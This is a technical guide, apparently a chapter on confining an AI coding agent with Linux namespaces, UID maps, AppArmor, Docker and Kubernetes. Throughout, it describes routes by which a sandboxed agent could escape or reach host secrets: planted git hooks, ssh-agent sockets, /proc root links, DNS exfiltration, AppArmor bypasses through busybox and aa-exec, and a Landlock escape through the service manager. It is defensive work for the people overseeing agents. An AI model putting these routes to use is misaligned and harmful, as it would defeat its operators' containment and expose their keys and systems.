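
### A bind mount grants access to the real files

Through the bind mount, the agent edits the developer's actual repository, and each change takes effect on the host immediately. The kernel still checks permissions, so the agent has the same access to those files as user 1000.

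Code that the agent writes to the repository can also run outside the sandbox. Git runs scripts, called hooks, from the .git directory. If the agent adds a hook, the developer may later trigger it by running git outside the sandbox, where the hook has access to everything she owns. Mounting .git read-only prevents this, but she then has to make the commits herself. The build scripts usually have to stay writable, so she should read the agent's changes before running the build on the host.

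Binding /dev/null over a secret file in the repository, such as a .env file that contains passwords, does not reliably hide it from the agent. Since Linux 3.18, a process on the host can delete or replace a file that is a mount point only in another mount namespace, and the kernel then removes the mount there. Many editors save a file by writing a new one and renaming it over the old. If the developer saves .env this way while the agent is running, the mount disappears and the agent can read the passwords in the new file. Secrets should therefore be kept outside any directory that is visible in the sandbox.

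### Masking /proc and /sys

The kernel generates the contents of /proc and /sys when a process reads them, and writing to some entries changes how the kernel behaves. Many entries apply to the whole machine, whatever namespace the process is in. For example, /proc/kcore presents the machine's memory as a file, and writing to /proc/sysrq-trigger can restart the machine.

Docker's default configuration covers 12 such paths, including /proc/kcore, /proc/keys and /sys/firmware. It also covers each processor's directory of overheating data. It makes five other paths read-only, including /proc/sys and /proc/sysrq-trigger, and mounts all of /sys read-only. runc covers a file by bind-mounting /dev/null over it, and a directory by mounting an empty, read-only tmpfs over it.

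Docker's developers have extended the list as people found leaks. *Add /proc/acpi to masked paths* (Murdaca) closed a gap that let a container switch the host's Bluetooth on and off or change its keyboard brightness. *Masked /proc/asound* (Schweder) hid a directory that could reveal whether the host was playing sound, recording or making a call. Comments in the current code link three more entries to security advisories. Given this history, the list probably still has gaps, so it is better to leave out /sys altogether if the build runs without it. Leaving out /proc is harder, because many programs read information about themselves there.

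Ordinary permissions already keep user 1000 from writing to most of these entries, since root owns them. The covers matter more when root in the container is also root on the host, as in Docker's default configuration, which creates mount, PID, network, IPC and UTS namespaces but no user namespace. For the developer's agent, the covers mainly help by hiding entries that any user could otherwise read.

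A process might try to avoid the covers by mounting a second, clean /proc. In a less privileged mount namespace, the kernel permits this only if the namespace already contains a complete /proc with no locked mounts over parts of it. As a result, a sandboxing tool that runs inside a Docker container and creates its own user namespace usually cannot mount a new /proc, because Docker's covers hide parts of the existing one.

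The same rule makes runc's "no pivot" mode risky. This mode moves the new root over the old one and then calls chroot, which leaves the host's complete /proc in the namespace. The kernel would therefore let the container mount another /proc with nothing covered. To prevent this, runc first unmounts or covers the host's copies of /proc and /sys. According to its source code, this protection is best-effort, and users should avoid the mode except in exceptional circumstances.

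### Process IDs

A PID namespace gives its members their own process numbers, starting from 1. The agent cannot signal the editor, but every process in the sandbox is also visible on the host under a second number, so the developer can stop a runaway test from an ordinary terminal.

When process 1 exits, the kernel kills all the others in the namespace, including any background server that a test left running. Process 1 also becomes the parent of orphaned processes and has to collect their exit status. If the agent program runs as process 1 and doesn't do this, dead processes accumulate and count towards the limit of 256. Sandboxes therefore often run a small dedicated program as process 1 instead.

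A new PID namespace needs a new /proc mount. Each mounted /proc shows the processes of one PID namespace, so an agent in a sandbox that keeps the host's /proc can still see the editor and its command line. If the agent also shares the host's user namespace, it can usually read the environment variables of the developer's other programs, which often contain access tokens. Each process's directory in /proc also contains a link to that process's root directory. The agent could follow such a link to the host's file tree, even if the sandbox's own mounts hide it.

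### IPC, UTS, cgroup and time namespaces

An IPC (inter-process communication) namespace isolates System V shared memory, semaphores and message queues, as well as POSIX message queues. These are older ways for programs to exchange data through numbers or names instead of ordinary files. The namespace doesn't isolate the newer POSIX shared memory, which Linux stores as files in /dev/shm, so access to it depends on the mount namespace. Docker mounts a new tmpfs there.

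A UTS namespace has its own hostname and domain name for NIS, an old directory service. If a build script in the sandbox changes the hostname, the change applies only to the sandbox. This avoids confusion but protects nothing on the developer's list.

A cgroup namespace changes only the view of the cgroup tree. The limits on the hidden groups above the sandbox's own still apply.

Time namespaces, added in Linux 5.6, give their members separate offsets for two clocks, one of which counts the time since boot. These offsets let an operator move a running container to another machine without a sudden jump in either clock. All time namespaces on a machine share the same time of day.

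### Network access

A network namespace has its own interfaces, addresses, routing table, firewall rules and port numbers. A new one contains only a loopback interface, which connects programs in the same namespace and starts switched off. The developer decides what else to add.

| Arrangement | What the agent can reach | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| No outside interface | Servers that it starts itself, once loopback is on | Sockets in the file tree |
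| Private interface | Usually the whole internet, often the local network too | Every destination that the host's firewall does not block |
| Proxy with an allowlist, no other route | The hosts on the list | Anything that those hosts accept, including uploads |

A network namespace with no outside interface works well for test runs, which seldom need to reach outside hosts. However, package installation and the agent's calls to its model will fail. The developer could run the agent program outside the namespace and only its commands inside, but then any file edits the program makes itself would also happen outside.

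A private interface is normally one end of a veth pair, two virtual interfaces that work like the ends of a cable. The other end is on the host, which forwards the traffic. This keeps the agent from reaching services that listen only on the host's loopback interface, such as a development database without a password. A sandbox that shares the host's network namespace loses this protection. A veth pair does not itself restrict where the agent sends data. The operator can add firewall rules, but they belong on the host's side, because a process with CAP_NET_ADMIN over the sandbox's network namespace can change the rules inside it. Filtering by IP address also works poorly for package registries, because many share changing addresses with unrelated sites.

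A proxy on the host can filter by hostname instead. It checks each requested host against a short list and connects only to the model provider and the package registry. The sandbox must have no other route, because a program with access to an ordinary network interface can ignore the proxy settings and connect directly. The proxy can also look up addresses, so the sandbox needs no DNS access, which an agent could otherwise use to smuggle out data.

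When traffic is encrypted, an ordinary proxy has access to the host name but not to the page or account the agent is using. Wang and Zheng recommend rules for individual web requests, which require a proxy that decrypts the traffic and a sandbox that trusts the proxy's certificate. Without such rules, an agent influenced by an attacker could upload the source code to the attacker's account with the model provider. The proxy is still the best of these arrangements for the developer's build, and she can run the tests in a separate namespace without the proxy.

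These controls only partly cover Unix sockets, which connect programs on one machine. According to the Linux man-pages' *network_namespaces(7)*, a network namespace isolates Unix sockets with abstract names, which don't appear in the file tree. Other Unix sockets have a path there, and any process that can reach the path and has permission can connect, whatever its network namespace. Mounting the socket read-only does not prevent this.

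A sandbox tool can use this by binding the proxy's socket into a sandbox that has no outside interface. Since most programs expect a network address, a small relay inside the sandbox listens on loopback and forwards traffic to the socket. But the developer's login session also has sockets, including one for ssh-agent, a program that holds her unlocked SSH keys and signs with them on request. An AI agent that can reach this socket can log in to her servers even though ~/.ssh is absent from the sandbox, so the sandbox's /run should contain only the sockets it needs.

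### A privileged process can change its view back

The rebuilt tree restricts the agent only while the agent lacks the privilege to change it. A process with CAP_SYS_ADMIN in the initial user namespace can unmount whatever hides parts of /proc and /sys, make read-only mounts writable and mount more filesystems. If it can also open the device file for the laptop's disk, it can mount the whole disk, including ~/.ssh, inside its own tree. Disk encryption does not prevent this while the laptop is running, because the unlocked volume also has a device file. Locked mounts do not help in a default Docker container, because its mount namespace belongs to the same user namespace as the host's.

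By default, Docker withholds CAP_SYS_ADMIN from its containers. According to Docker's documentation, its seccomp filter also denies the calls for unmounting and for creating namespaces. An operator who grants the capability to make a single mount work inside the container loses both safeguards, because the filter then permits these calls too.

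## Separating root in the sandbox from root on the host: user namespaces

Package installers and build scripts often expect to run as root. A sandbox can run them as user ID 0 inside a user namespace without giving them control of the host.

### Creating a user namespace

A process creates a user namespace with one of two system calls: clone, which starts a new process inside it, or unshare, which moves the calling process into it. Ordinary users have been able to do this since Linux 3.8 (February 2013). According to the Linux manual page *user_namespaces(7)*, the process inside then holds every capability in the new namespace and none in the namespace it came from, even if it was root there. It cannot go back, because joining a user namespace requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN in that namespace.

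User namespaces form a tree with at most 32 nested levels, and each new namespace is a child of its creator's namespace. A capability held in one namespace also applies in every namespace below it, but not in any above. The kernel records the creator's user ID as the owner of the new namespace, and any process with that ID in the parent namespace has all capabilities over the new one. The developer can therefore administer the agent's sandbox from an ordinary terminal, and so can a second agent that she runs under her account without a sandbox.

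A process usually loses these capabilities when it starts another program, unless its user ID inside the namespace is 0. A sandbox tool therefore has to assign user IDs before it starts a command that needs root. If the agent never needs root, the tool can assign it a nonzero ID inside the namespace, so the agent's shell starts with no capabilities. The agent could regain a full set by creating another user namespace, if the host's settings allow it.

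### Where a capability counts

Every mount, network, PID or other namespace permanently belongs to the user namespace its creator was in when creating it. When a process attempts a privileged operation, the kernel finds the namespace that governs the resource, then the user namespace that owns it, and checks whether the process has the required capability there.

*User Namespaces* (Kerrisk, 2023), a set of training slides, shows a process with its own user and UTS namespaces that uses the host's network namespace. The process is root inside its user namespace and holds every capability there. It can change its hostname because its user namespace owns the UTS namespace, but it cannot change the firewall because the initial user namespace owns the network namespace.

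Sandbox tools usually request several namespaces in one call. The kernel then creates the user namespace first, so the others belong to it. If a tool with root on the host creates the mount namespace first and the user namespace afterwards, root in the sandbox has no power over the mounts.

Some resources belong to no namespace. For these, the kernel requires the capability in the initial user namespace, which nobody in the sandbox has.

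| Root in the sandbox tries to | Result | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Change the hostname | Works | The sandbox has its own UTS namespace |
| Make a bind mount, or mount a tmpfs | Works | The sandbox has its own mount namespace |
| Mount an overlayfs, which lays one directory over another | Works since Linux 5.11 | The sandbox has its own mount namespace |
| Configure a network interface | Works | The sandbox has its own network namespace |
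| Mount the laptop's disk | Fails | Needs CAP_SYS_ADMIN in the initial user namespace |
| Load a kernel module | Fails | Needs CAP_SYS_MODULE there |
| Set the clock | Fails | Needs CAP_SYS_TIME there |
| Create a device file | Fails | Needs CAP_MKNOD there |

No namespace owns the files on a disk, so a process can use CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE on a file only if the file's owner and group both have IDs in the process's user namespace.

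### Two UID maps

Each line of a UID map has three numbers: the first ID inside the namespace, the first ID outside it, and the length of the range. Groups have a separate map in the same format. Kerrisk runs a small program as user 1000 to show what happens before a map exists. The program holds all capabilities in its new namespace, but its user ID appears there as 65534, the overflow ID that the kernel reports for any ID with no mapping in the namespace.

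The map "0 100000 65536" translates ID *n* in the sandbox to ID 100000 + *n* on the host, for *n* from 0 to 65535. Root in the sandbox is user 100000 on the host, and user 1000 in the sandbox is user 101000. Neither host ID has an account.

The map "0 1000 1" defines only one user ID inside the sandbox, 0 (root), and maps it to user 1000 on the host, which is the developer's own account.

| Owner on the host | Typical files | Owner shown with "0 100000 65536" | Owner shown with "0 1000 1" |
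|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | /etc/shadow, sudo | 65534 | 65534 |
| 1000 | The repository, the SSH keys | 65534 | 0 |
| 100000 | Files that root creates in the first sandbox | 0 | 65534 |
| 101000 | Files that user 1000 creates in the first sandbox | 1000 | 65534 |

The kernel decides file access by translating the process's IDs into those of the initial user namespace and comparing them with the file's owner and group. Suppose the developer's private key, readable only by its owner, is still in the sandbox's file tree. With the first map, the kernel compares 100000 with 1000 and applies the permission bits for other users, so root in the sandbox cannot read the key. CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE does not help, because user 1000 on the host has no ID inside the sandbox. With the second map, the process is user 1000 and owns the key, so the kernel opens it. According to Red Hat's *rootless podman*, a process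 in a container with such a map can reach only the files that the person who started it can reach, whichever user it appears to be. For an agent, those files include everything the developer wants to protect from it.

The first map doesn't hide files either. If the host's files are visible in the sandbox, the agent can still read those open to all users, such as /etc/passwd or a token that a program saved with careless permissions. Switching to user 65534 inside the sandbox gives the agent no extra access to the files shown under the overflow ID, because that user is 165534 on the host and does not own them.

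A user namespace protects little if its map includes the host's root. With the map "0 0 65536", root in the sandbox has no capabilities on the host but is still user 0 there, so it owns /etc/shadow and many kernel settings under /proc/sys. It can change them if they are in its file tree.

The single-ID map is inconvenient for some builds because any attempt to switch to a second user, or to make that user the owner of a file, fails. Rootless Containers' *User Namespaces* therefore describes one ID as insufficient for containers that need several users.

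### Who may write a map

The kernel accepts only one write to each map. The writer must be in the new namespace or its parent, and must hold CAP_SETUID in the new one. Every outside ID must also exist in the parent namespace. An agent confined to "0 100000 65536" can create further namespaces, but all their IDs will still map to host IDs 100000 to 165535.

A process that also holds CAP_SETUID in the parent namespace can map any IDs that exist there. Without that capability, a process can write only one line, mapping its own user ID, and only for a namespace that the same user created. The developer can therefore write "0 1000 1" without help, or "1000 1000 1" if the agent does not need root. She cannot write "0 0 1" to map to the host's root, or "0 1001 1" to map to a colleague's user ID.

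Two further rules closed security holes. Since Linux 5.12, a map that includes the parent's root requires the capability CAP_SETFCAP. Earlier, a root process without this capability could use a new namespace to attach capabilities to a program file that were also valid in the parent. The second rule requires an ordinary user to permanently disable setgroups, the system call that changes a process's list of groups, before writing a group map. Some files allow their group less access than everyone else, so a member who could leave the group would gain access.

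To use the map "0 100000 65536", the developer needs subordinate user IDs, which are host IDs set aside for her namespaces. Arch Linux's *SUBUID(5)* describes /etc/subuid, the file that lists them. Each line gives a user, the first ID in that user's range and the number of IDs. A privileged helper program, newuidmap, writes the map for her. shadow-utils' *NEWUIDMAP(1)* (2026) explains that the program first checks that she owns the target process and that /etc/subuid grants her every outside ID she requests. Its counterpart, newgidmap, does the same for groups.

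The ID ranges of different users must not overlap, or processes in one person's sandbox would own files in another's. The ranges should also avoid the IDs of real accounts. The example in Red Hat's *Understanding user namespaces with rootless containers* gives a user 65,536 IDs starting at 10000, which would be a mistake on a network where staff accounts have IDs in that range. Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines, would not allow that range for its own containers because it refuses any that start below 65536.

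### A set-user-ID program under each map

When a process in a user namespace runs a set-user-ID program, the process takes on the user ID that the file's owner maps to inside the namespace. If the file's owner or group has no mapping there, the kernel runs the program but ignores the set-user-ID bit.

Suppose the sandbox shares /usr with the host, and the agent runs sudo, which the host's root owns. Neither map includes the host's root, so sudo runs as the agent's own host user. With "0 100000 65536", that is host user 101000 for an agent with inside ID 1000. With "0 1000 1", it is host user 1000. Sudo therefore gives the agent no extra power over the host, even on a laptop where the developer has set it to work without a password.

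A container image often includes its own copy of sudo. Under the first map, the image's files belong to host user 100000, which is root in the sandbox. When an agent with inside ID 1000 runs this sudo, the process becomes root in the sandbox and gains capabilities there, but on the host it only changes from user 101000 to user 100000. Under the second map, the only files with a mapped owner are the developer's, and the agent already has her ID.

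The maps also determine which host user owns the programs that the agent leaves behind. In a container without a user namespace, a set-user-ID program that root places in the shared repository belongs to the host's root. Anyone who starts it outside the container runs code the agent chose as root on the laptop. With the first map, the program would belong to host user 100000, and with the second to the developer, so starting it would not make anyone root.

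### With and without a mount namespace

A mount namespace with a rebuilt file tree controls which files root in the sandbox can refer to by path, while a user namespace controls which of those files it can open or change and what else its capabilities let it do. The table assumes that the process is root with all capabilities and that nothing else restricts it.

| | Host's user namespace | Own user namespace |
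|---|---|---|
| Host's mount namespace | Sees the host's whole file tree. Can change every file, the mounts, the clock and the kernel itself | Sees the host's whole file tree. Can change only what its outside ID may change: with "0 1000 1", all the developer's files. Cannot mount anything |
| Own mount namespace, rebuilt tree | Sees only the rebuilt tree at first. Can change every file in it, load a kernel module, or mount the laptop's disk and reach the rest | Sees only the rebuilt tree. Can change the files that its outside ID may change, and its own mounts except those that the kernel has locked |

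The setup in the top right cell is easy to create by accident. One option of the unshare command creates a user namespace and starts a shell that has user ID 0 and all capabilities inside it. That shell can still read all of the developer's keys, even though it looks sandboxed. Docker's default containers are in the bottom left cell, although Docker withholds the most dangerous capabilities from them.

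The table doesn't cover processes or the network. With the map "0 1000 1", an agent that shares the host's PID namespace can stop the developer's editor, because when one process signals another, the kernel compares their user IDs outside the namespace.

### File ownership and ID-mapped mounts

The map that protects the developer's keys also keeps the agent from working on her repository. The files belong to host user 1000, who has no ID inside the sandbox under "0 100000 65536", so even root in the sandbox cannot write to them. The developer could give the files to host user 100000, but she would then no longer own them. She could also make them writable by everyone, but then any account on the laptop could change them.

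The map "0 1000 1" avoids this, because files that root creates in the sandbox belong to the developer. Rootless container tools combine it with a subordinate range for the remaining IDs, and the problem returns when a container uses a second user. In the Docker forum thread *Map more UID on rootless Docker and mount volume*, a developer reports that files created by any non-root user in the container belong to a host ID with no account. According to the reply, only the container's root corresponds to the host user.

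Linux 5.12 introduced a better solution, the ID-mapped mount, which applies a UID map to the files under one mount. The files seem to have different owners there, while the disk and all other mounts stay as they are. Suppose the sandbox uses "0 100000 65536", and the repository's mount has the map "1000 101000 1". The kernel then translates the owner of a source file in two steps:

1. The disk records user 1000 as the owner, and the mount's map turns this into 101000.
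2. The sandbox's map shows 101000 as inside ID 1000.

An agent that runs as ID 1000 inside the namespace therefore owns the repository's files. When it creates a file, the translation is reversed and the disk records the developer as the owner, so she can edit the file as usual. If the agent finds her SSH key through some other mount, the kernel compares 101000 with 1000 and refuses access. This setup lets the agent use the repository without having the developer's identity, provided that the group IDs have matching maps.

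Setting up an ID-mapped mount requires root's help. According to the Linux man-pages' *mount_setattr* (2025), the caller needs CAP_SYS_ADMIN in the user namespace where the filesystem was mounted, which for the laptop's disk is the initial namespace. The filesystem must also support such mounts, as ext4 and XFS have since Linux 5.12, Btrfs since 5.15 and tmpfs since 6.3. The mount must be new, with no files open for writing, and its map cannot change later.

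Changing the owner of every file with chown takes a long time for a large directory and affects everyone who uses the files. An ID-mapped mount takes one system call, regardless of the number of files, and its effect ends with the mount. Kubernetes originally used chown for its user namespaces and found that it made start-up very slow with large volumes.

Kubernetes now applies a container's whole ID map to its volumes, instead of mapping a single ID as in the example above. The design document, *KEP-127* (2021), describes a configuration file that belongs to the host's root and is mounted into a container whose root is host user 65536. With an ordinary mount, the file appears to belong to the user `nobody`, and the container can read it only if its permissions let every user do so. An ID-mapped mount makes it appear to belong to the container's root instead.

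The whole map is convenient, but it lets root in the container create files owned by the host's root on disk, including set-user-ID programs. If the volume is a directory that people on the host also use, this creates the same danger described for containers without a user namespace. The single-ID map avoids this danger because root in the sandbox has no ID on that mount and so cannot create files there.

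### Docker, Podman and Kubernetes

Container tools differ in whether they use a user namespace, which map they choose, and whether the tool itself runs as root.

| Arrangement | The tool runs as | Root in the container is, on the host | If a process escapes with its IDs unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker's default | Root | Root | It owns root's files and keeps the container's capabilities |
| Docker with userns-remap | Root | The first subordinate ID, the same for all containers | It can use what is open to everybody, and the other containers' files |
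| Rootless Docker or Podman | The developer | The developer | It can use everything the developer owns |
| Kubernetes with hostUsers: false | Root | A high ID, different for each group of containers | It can use what is open to everybody |

Docker warns that, in its default setup, members of the "docker" group have root-level privileges. Many developers join this group to avoid typing sudo, and an agent that runs outside a container under such an account has the same privileges.

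Docker's userns-remap setting moves containers into a user namespace but leaves the Docker service running as root. The example in Docker's *Isolate containers with a user namespace* maps root in the container to host user 231072. The setting applies to the whole service, and all containers share one range of IDs. It cannot be combined with the host's PID or network namespace, and a privileged container has to opt out of it. The operator must set the ownership of shared directories beforehand. Docker stores remapped images separately, so turning the setting on hides existing ones. Docker prefers that applications run as an ordinary user inside the container, and recommends remapping for those that must run as root.

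Rootless Docker runs the service inside the user namespace as well. According to Docker's *Rootless mode*, only the two helpers that write ID maps keep special privileges, and each user needs at least 65,536 subordinate IDs. Docker's *UID/GID mapping* explains that root in the container maps to the host user who runs the service, and user 1 maps to the first subordinate ID. If the developer's range starts at 100000, user 1000 in her container is host user 100999. With userns-remap and the same range, it would be host user 101000, so files created under one setup have the wrong owner under the other.

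Rootless mode keeps an escaped process from becoming root on the host, but if it was root in the container, it now runs as the developer and has access to her SSH keys. An agent that can reach the service's socket gains the same access without escaping. Userns-remap protects her keys from an escaped process, but a flaw in the service could still compromise the whole machine.

Rootless mode also weakens other layers. Docker's *Troubleshooting* lists AppArmor among the unsupported features, and notes that networking is slower because an ordinary program handles the traffic instead of the kernel. Docker's *Tips* warns that Docker ignores limits on memory, processor time and the number of processes unless the host uses cgroup version 2 and systemd. Even then, systemd usually delegates only the memory and process controllers to ordinary users, so the developer has to change systemd's configuration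 to limit the agent's processor time.

She can avoid most of the conflict between giving the agent root in the sandbox and protecting her keys by creating a separate account for the agent on the laptop, with its own subordinate ID range, and running the rootless tool there. A process that escapes then runs as the agent's user, which owns none of her files. The agent can work on a clone of the repository in its own home directory, and she can fetch its commits after reading them.

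An operator who runs agents for many people may prefer Kubernetes, which groups containers into pods. The line "hostUsers: false" in a pod's description gives the pod its own user namespace. Kubernetes (2026) declared the feature generally available in version 1.36 in April, ten years after the first proposal. A pod without the line still shares the host's user namespace. The kubelet, the program that manages pods on each machine, gives each pod with its own namespace a separate set of 65,536 host IDs, so a process that escapes from one pod does not own the files of another. At the default maximum of 110 pods per machine, this takes 7,208,960 IDs.

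Kubernetes' *User Namespaces* sets out the requirements and limits:

- In practice the machine needs Linux 6.3 or later, because Kubernetes delivers passwords and tokens to pods on a tmpfs. The container runtime must also be recent, for example runc 1.2 with containerd 2.0.
- Every volume needs a filesystem that supports ID-mapped mounts. NFS, a common network filesystem, does not.
- The pod cannot use raw disks, or the host's network, PID or IPC namespace. Kubernetes' *KEP-5607* (2025) proposes to permit the host's network, through an experimental setting that is off by default.

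Old versions of Kubernetes ignore the line and start the pod without a user namespace. According to KEP-127, version 1.33 is the first where an operator can count on the pod to either get its namespace or fail to start. On any version, the operator can check by listing processes on the host, where the pod's root processes should appear under a high user ID.

Pods with their own user namespace can hold capabilities that would otherwise be too dangerous. CAP_NET_ADMIN then applies only to the pod's own network, and CAP_SYS_MODULE has no effect. This suits an agent whose tests need to configure network interfaces or mount filesystems.

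The kubelet and the container runtime still run as root outside the pod's namespace, so the setting does not protect the host from flaws in those programs. Kubernetes (2026) lists several such flaws, including CVE-2026-53488 in containerd, which could let a crafted container image run commands on the host. A separate feature, in beta since version 1.37, runs these programs in a user namespace too, under an ordinary account, and can be combined with the pod setting. The announcement suggests using it to run a coding agent and a test cluster under a dedicated local account, much like the arrangement for the developer's laptop. Upgrading does not switch existing machines to this mode, because someone has to create the user namespace first, for instance with rootless Docker.

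How much a user namespace helps against a kernel flaw depends on the flaw. The same announcement states that user namespaces are not effective against kernel vulnerabilities, but according to KEP-127 they should help against some. A demonstration by Kubernetes (2025) supports KEP-127 in one case, the cgroup escape CVE-2022-0492, which a pod's user namespace stopped. The escape had to write to a file owned by the host's root, and root in the pod is a different user. User namespaces do not stop an attack through a flaw that lets a process alter the kernel's memory, because the process can then replace its own user ID and capabilities, whatever the map contains. They can also make such an attack easier, since they let ordinary users reach kernel code that only root could otherwise call.

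## Deciding who may create user namespaces

Bubblewrap and rootless Podman can build the developer's sandbox without root privileges only because she is allowed to create user namespaces. The kernel gives the same permission to every program running under her account, including the agent's commands. Any of these programs can create a namespace to reach kernel code that ordinary users otherwise can't, and a flaw in that code may let a process with root in the namespace gain root on the host. The maintainers of Linux distributions disagree about whether the convenience is worth that risk.

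### What a new namespace opens

Unprivileged users cannot change the host's firewall, but their programs can create a user namespace and a network namespace together, which gives them CAP_NET_ADMIN over the new network. With that capability, a program can write firewall rules there and configure traffic control, the part of the kernel that delays, drops or edits packets. These rules affect only the private network, but the host's kernel processes them, so a malformed rule that corrupts kernel memory endangers the whole machine. The kernel also loads many networking modules on demand, so a process can reach a component that nobody on the machine has ever used.

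*Update unprivileged_userns_restriction* (Johansen, 2023), a documentation page for the security module AppArmor, lists flaws of this kind. Exploiting CVE-2022-25636 required permission to add firewall rules, and exploiting CVE-2020-14386 required CAP_NET_RAW, which gives access to raw network packets. An ordinary user could get either permission by creating a user namespace.

Edera's *User Namespaces Are Not a Security Boundary* measures how much more of the kernel a container can reach with user namespaces. Edera, which sells stronger isolation, tested 40 kernel operations from an unprivileged container on Amazon's Kubernetes service. The container could reach 8 of them without user namespaces and 29 with them, an increase of 262%. Edera chose the 40 operations itself, and a reachable operation does not necessarily have a flaw.

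### How many exploits need a user namespace

According to Johansen, 44% of the exploits in a Google report (Google, 2023) required unprivileged user namespaces. The report covers 42 kernel exploits that researchers submitted to Google's reward programme. Google opened the programme to attacks on its Kubernetes service and the underlying kernel in 2020, and by August 2022 it offered up to $133,000 per submission.

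These researchers chose their own targets, had a financial reason to submit whatever worked, and could stop at the first method that succeeded, so their exploits are not a random sample of kernel flaws or a record of real attacks. A ban on creating namespaces would have stopped 44% of the exploits as submitted, though some of the researchers might have found another way.

More than half of the exploits would have worked despite a ban. In the year before the report, 60% of submissions attacked io_uring, a fast input/output interface that needs no capability. Google disabled io_uring on its production servers and in ChromeOS, and used a seccomp filter to keep Android apps from using it. In *Our learnings from 42 Linux kernel exploits, we are limiting io_uring*, a reply to the announcement, Solar Designer (2023) pointed to an io_uring exploit on a Pixel 7 phone and asked whether the filter had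 failed to prevent it. He also wondered whether an app might exploit such a flaw without calling io_uring directly.

Figures from later years will be hard to compare with the 44%, because Google's current programme pays an extra $20,000 for an exploit that works without unprivileged user namespaces. This gives researchers a reason to avoid these namespaces even where they would make the work easier.

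### Three policies

| Policy | Who can still create a user namespace | Cost to agent tools | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid creation on the host | Nobody, or only root | Bubblewrap and rootless containers fail | Kernel flaws that need no namespace |
| Permit named launchers | Programs that the administrator has approved | Each sandbox tool needs a profile | Misuse of the approved programs |
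| Forbid creation inside the sandbox | Any program outside it | Browser tests and nested sandboxes may fail | Programs that run outside the sandbox |

An administrator can block the creation of user namespaces with a sysctl, a kernel setting that takes effect without a restart. One sysctl, user.max_user_namespaces, limits how many each user can create. Setting it to 0 stops all users, including root, so Docker's userns-remap and Kubernetes pods with their own user namespace fail. Debian and Ubuntu kernels also have kernel.unprivileged_userns_clone, which stops only ordinary users when set to 0.

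On a server where a root service starts all the agents, preventing ordinary users from creating user namespaces disrupts little, because the service can still create them for the agents. The same restriction breaks much more on a desktop. Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction* describes a host-wide ban as an emergency measure, since desktop environments, Flatpak applications and container runtimes all need user namespaces. Coding agents need them too. Claude Code's sandbox uses bubblewrap on Linux, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*.

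### Ubuntu's list of permitted programs

Ubuntu 23.10 and 24.04 introduced a restriction on which programs may create user namespaces. AppArmor attaches a set of rules, called a profile, to a program, and the profile can allow the program to create user namespaces. AppArmor can stop other programs from creating a namespace, or let them create one but withhold the capabilities inside it. Ubuntu ships permissive profiles for software that needs namespaces, including the file manager Nautilus, which uses namespaces to generate thumbnails.

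In January 2025 the security company Qualys reported three ways around the restriction. Each let a local attacker create a user namespace with full administrative capabilities, according to Abbasi (2025), in *Qualys TRU Discovers Three Bypasses of Ubuntu Unprivileged User Namespace Restrictions*. All three took advantage of programs that Ubuntu had approved:

- A process without a profile could use the aa-exec tool to switch to a permissive one. Setting kernel.apparmor_restrict_unprivileged_unconfined to 1 prevents this.
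- A process could run its commands through busybox, a shell that is installed by default and has a permissive profile. Disabling that profile closes the gap, but busybox can then no longer create namespaces.
- A process could make an approved program load the attacker's code through LD_PRELOAD, a variable that names extra libraries for a program to load. Removing broad profiles leaves fewer programs to misuse in this way.

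Ubuntu replied that these were limitations of a hardening feature, not vulnerabilities. The bypasses gave an attacker only what most other distributions already allowed by default, and the attacker still needed a kernel flaw to become root on the host. Ubuntu also argued that imperfect protection was better than none, because it still benefited programs that had their own strict profile or that an attacker could not use to start a general-purpose shell. It recommended the changes above for the aa-exec and busybox gaps and promised to close the remaining ones with new AppArmor features.

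This reply is fair for a web server with a strict profile, but it helps less with a coding agent. The agent regularly starts shells, so without a strict profile or an outer sandbox it can run busybox to get around the restriction. An administrator also needs to check whether the container manager LXD is installed, since LXD turns off the whole restriction while running.

Qualys' *Three bypasses of Ubuntu's unprivileged user namespace restrictions* opens by quoting the case for a stricter policy from a history of Linux security. According to that history, unprivileged user namespaces exposed many interfaces "that previously saw little security scrutiny", and the exposed surface is not shrinking. Qualys later disclosed nine flaws in AppArmor itself under the name CrackArmor. University of Toronto's *Vulnerability advisory CrackArmor* (2026) warned that they let an ordinary user bypass the namespace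 restriction and become root. A kernel update fixes them.

### When a restriction weakens the agent's sandbox

Ubuntu's default restriction on user namespaces can leave an agent with a weaker sandbox than it would have on a distribution without the restriction. *Admin Hardening Options*, the documentation of a sandbox for coding agents on shared research computers, reports that Ubuntu 24.04 prevents bubblewrap from working. The tool then falls back on Landlock, which gives the agent no mount namespace and no separate /tmp. As of Linux 6.11, Landlock also could not block connections to Unix sockets, so an agent could use the user's service manager to start a program outside the sandbox and read the user's SSH keys. The documentation calls this a full escape and requires administrators who rely on Landlock to disable that service manager. Bubblewrap prevents this escape by giving the sandbox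 an empty /run.

The documentation recommends an AppArmor profile for bubblewrap and describes the effort as low. However, bubblewrap is designed to run any command the user gives it, so a profile that simply permits namespaces creates the same gap as busybox. The AppArmor project's own profile avoids this by letting bubblewrap set up the sandbox while denying capabilities to the programs it starts. Ubuntu suggests basing a profile on that one, but only for administrators who know AppArmor well, because Flatpak and other software also use bubblewrap.

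The alternative in the documentation is firejail, a sandbox tool that runs as a set-user-ID program owned by root. Developers of browsers and rootless containers object to relying on such programs. If ordinary users cannot create namespaces, a program with root's privileges has to create them, and a flaw in that program can give an attacker root without any flaw in the kernel. Chromium, for example, isolates web pages with user namespaces and uses a set-user-ID helper where it can't create them. By default, Debian let only root create user namespaces until 2021, when it accepted this argument and opened them to all users in version 11 so that browsers and container tools could do without such helpers.

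Supporters and opponents of unprivileged user namespaces are weighing different risks. A set-user-ID helper is a small program that its developers can audit, but a single flaw in it can be enough to give an attacker root. User namespaces remove the need for this helper, but they expose a large amount of kernel code to every program on the machine. Allowing only a few listed launchers to create user namespaces reduces both risks, provided that somebody maintains the list.

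### Forbidding further namespaces inside the sandbox

The developer can let the launcher create its namespaces and then prevent the agent from creating more. Bubblewrap's `--disable-userns` option does this. Bubblewrap creates a user namespace, sets the limit there to one further user namespace, and uses up that allowance by moving into a nested one before it starts the agent. The kernel counts every new namespace against the limits of all the namespaces above it, so the agent cannot create another, and it cannot raise the limit from inside the nested namespace. A seccomp filter can also block the system calls that create namespaces, as Docker's default filter does.

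If the sandbox bans creating user namespaces, an agent that starts without capabilities cannot gain them through a new namespace, and it cannot reach the firewall and traffic control code. The ban applies only inside the sandbox, so the developer's browser and file manager keep working.

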